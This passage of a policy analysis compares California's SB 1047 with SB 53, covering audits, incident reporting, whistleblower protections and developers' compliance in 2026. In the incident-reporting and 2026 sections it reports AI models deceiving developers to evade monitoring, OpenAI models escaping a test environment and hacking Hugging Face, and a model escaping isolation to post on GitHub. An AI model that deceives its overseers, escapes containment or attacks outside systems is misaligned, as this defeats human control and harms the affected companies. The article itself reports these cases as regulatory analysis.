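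The bill's text does not support these predictions. A developer whose tests showed that its model lacked the dangerous abilities, even after determined fine-tuning, could have published it. The state could have sued only over a breach of the bill, not merely because a third party caused harm. Because the bill prohibited only *unreasonable* risks, releasing a model could be reasonable even if some possibility of catastrophe remained, which the Chamber had questioned.

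The Chamber could have made a better argument. Unlike the duty to add safeguards, the ban on release did not mention reasonable care, so on a strict reading, a developer that had tested carefully and missed a danger would have broken the ban. The section-by-section summary defined an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which suggests that the drafters expected courts to ask what a sensible developer would have thought. The definition leaves unclear how much such a developer had to know.

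The bill also did not specify whether a model's benefits could justify its risks. Understanding AI described a hypothetical open model that helps attackers cause $500 million of damage but helps many more people find and fix weaknesses in their software. Negligence law usually takes such benefits into account, and the August change to reasonable care made a court more likely to do so here. The article predicted that cautious company lawyers would advise against publishing while this was uncertain.

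Organisations that publish or host open models were worried but mostly more measured than the Chamber. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that developers could not responsibly certify some of the outcomes the bill required, especially for derivatives. A week later, the amendments replaced the reasonable assurance standard, which the signatories had called open-ended, and removed the Frontier Model Division, whose discretion over the thresholds had troubled them, but kept the duties on derivatives. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the changes did little for academic institutions and open-source communities. After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still asked Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill "may do" to open source.

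Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could observe how publishers of open-weight models would have responded. In July 2024, Understanding AI wrote that the bill would hardly affect open release if developers learned to train strong models for less than $100 million. If costs rose moderately above that figure, it wrote, companies might keep their best models closed and publish only weaker ones, leaving startups that relied on open weights to build on those.

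## The same claim made for the 2025 law, SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of AI experts to recommend rules for the most powerful models. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

While SB 53 awaited the governor's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office repeated its 2024 claim almost unchanged, although the text of the legislation was now very different. In a press release titled *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office noted that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test for safety and establish safety protocols, and wrote that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

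### The two texts side by side

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces its condition on training costs with one on revenue. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies above the computing threshold that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties and are exempt from the law's main penalty.

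The law addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for unreleased model weights and the use of outside evaluators.

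| Subject | SB 1047 (enrolled bill) | SB 53 (enacted law) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and safety protocol in place | No duty tied to the start of training | Dropped |
| Safety plan | Protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | Framework describing the company's own approach | Kept, but looser |
| Shutdown | Capability required | Nothing | Dropped |
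| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
| Audit | Yearly, by an outsider | None; the company describes how it uses third parties | Dropped |
| Statement of compliance | Yearly, signed by a senior officer | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Kept, but narrower |
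| Publication | Protocol and audit report | Framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Changed |
| Main penalty | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, only for harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no condition of harm | Changed |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Kept, but narrower |
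| Large computing clusters | Customer checks | Nothing | Dropped |

The dropped duties include the audit and the signed statement, the two parts of SB 1047 that the labs had most clearly not volunteered for. Legislators briefly tried to restore the audit. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed yearly audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the final text left them out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill grew weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

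SB 53 kept incident reporting but narrowed it considerably. SB 1047 would have required Larkspur to report the theft of its model's weights, even before anyone used them, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is reportable only once it has caused death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is reportable before anyone is hurt if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

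The whistleblower section is narrower in a similar way. If a Larkspur engineer who works on making the model faster notices a breach of the safety framework, the new section does not cover her, because assessing or managing these risks is not her job. California's general whistleblower law may still protect her.

Penalties are harder to rank because SB 53 is milder on catastrophes but stricter on paperwork. Larkspur spent $200 million on computing, so if someone was hurt, its first breach could have cost it up to $20 million under SB 1047, plus damages. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, and its penalty clause does not mention damages. But if Larkspur earns more than $500 million a year and fails to publish its framework, SB 53 allows a fine without the harm or imminent risk that SB 1047's main penalty required.

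### How much of SB 53 was already practice

SB 53's findings contain a version of Wiener's claim. The California Legislature wrote that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. This is more careful than the press release because it explains why a law was needed if the practice already existed.

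The duty to publish a transparency report is the easiest to match with existing practice. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish the intended uses, any restrictions, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Leading labs had for years published "system cards" or "model cards", which describe a model and how the company tested it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* that a developer counts as complying if it already discloses the required information in such a card.

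That rule determines where the information may appear, but a card must still contain all of it. A lab whose cards never mentioned outside evaluators would have had to add to them. A lab with thorough cards would have had almost no new work to do, and SB 1047 offered no comparable shortcut for its audit or statement of compliance.

More companies had also published safety policies by 2025, so Wiener's claim would have become somewhat truer even if the bill had stayed the same. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies, although twenty had by then promised to write one. The twelve included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which had not yet published theirs when Wiener described SB 1047 in the same terms.

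SB 53 still added several things that a conscientious lab was not already bound to do:

- report critical safety incidents to the state
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification
- run an anonymous channel for complaints, with monthly updates to whoever complained
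- pay a penalty if it broke its own framework or made a materially false statement about it

The last item codifies a promise in the usual sense. The first two gave the state information that companies had previously shared as they saw fit. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) told clients that the law imposed "new obligations" for public disclosure, risk assessment and incident reporting.

In the same press release, Wiener's office listed the incident reports and whistleblower protections, and boasted that the rule on deceptive models was the first of its kind in the world. The release omitted the summaries on internal use, and its examples of reportable incidents included "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), although the law generally requires actual harm for an incident to be reportable. A reader would still have understood that the bill did more than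 repeat old promises.

SB 53 left out the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company could not contain, so in one respect the claim was now wrong in the other direction. The law requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy, but it does not require the company to stop. The committee staff noted that the July draft did not "prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. The enacted text doesn't either, so a company can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

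The 2025 sentence was accurate. The commitments it named were testing and safety protocols, and the law required companies to publish and follow their plans for both. The duties the sentence left out appeared a few paragraphs later.

### What developers changed in 2026

Anthropic's account of its preparations supports Wiener. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published thirteen days before the law took effect, introduced a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic described much of the framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such commitments.

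But Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, and that was the document it changed in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development. SB 53's rule on justifying changes applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, so the company can still withdraw a promise that appears only in another document. It can even withdraw a promise in the compliance framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

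OpenAI seems to have made the same split. TensorFeed, a minor AI news site, reports that the company issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

The broadest outside review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The European Union has its own rules, so California's law can explain only part of this change. The reviewers also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The five companies' grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI, whose framework had no procedure linking a dangerous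 test result to a decision about release.

These reviewers included Sneha Revanur, whose organisation sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had urged Newsom to sign SB 53. They may have wanted more from companies than the law required, but a lack of sympathy for laws like it would not explain the low grades.

A law that makes companies follow their own plans also needs a way to check that they do. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (January 2026) concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". That is overstated, because a company can be fined for departing from its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) described the problem more precisely. It accepted that companies were legally bound by their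 commitments, but said there was no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The first public dispute went roughly that way. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore perhaps the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor with access to the company's internal documents to examine the matter, though the audit might not have settled it.

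A more serious test of the law came in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED describes a separate case in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

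SB 1047 might well have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Its list of incidents included the critical failure of technical controls and a model doing something a user had not requested, and it did not require that anyone be injured. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, or that the models fell below the bill's thresholds. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented this request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules.

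### The audit requirement in Illinois

Illinois went further than California with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. CSIS calls the audit requirement a "hard obligation", in contrast to SB 53, which only requires companies to disclose how much they used third parties.

Wiener's office welcomed the Illinois bill's audits as a national first, and the bill's backers do not appear to have described them as existing practice. Doing so would have been hard to defend. That same month, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but was still advising Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up a way of auditing its safety framework.

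California has since begun to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and create a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers. Nine days later he ordered officials to speed up that work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that his order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", which would bring back stronger forms of two duties California dropped after SB 1047.
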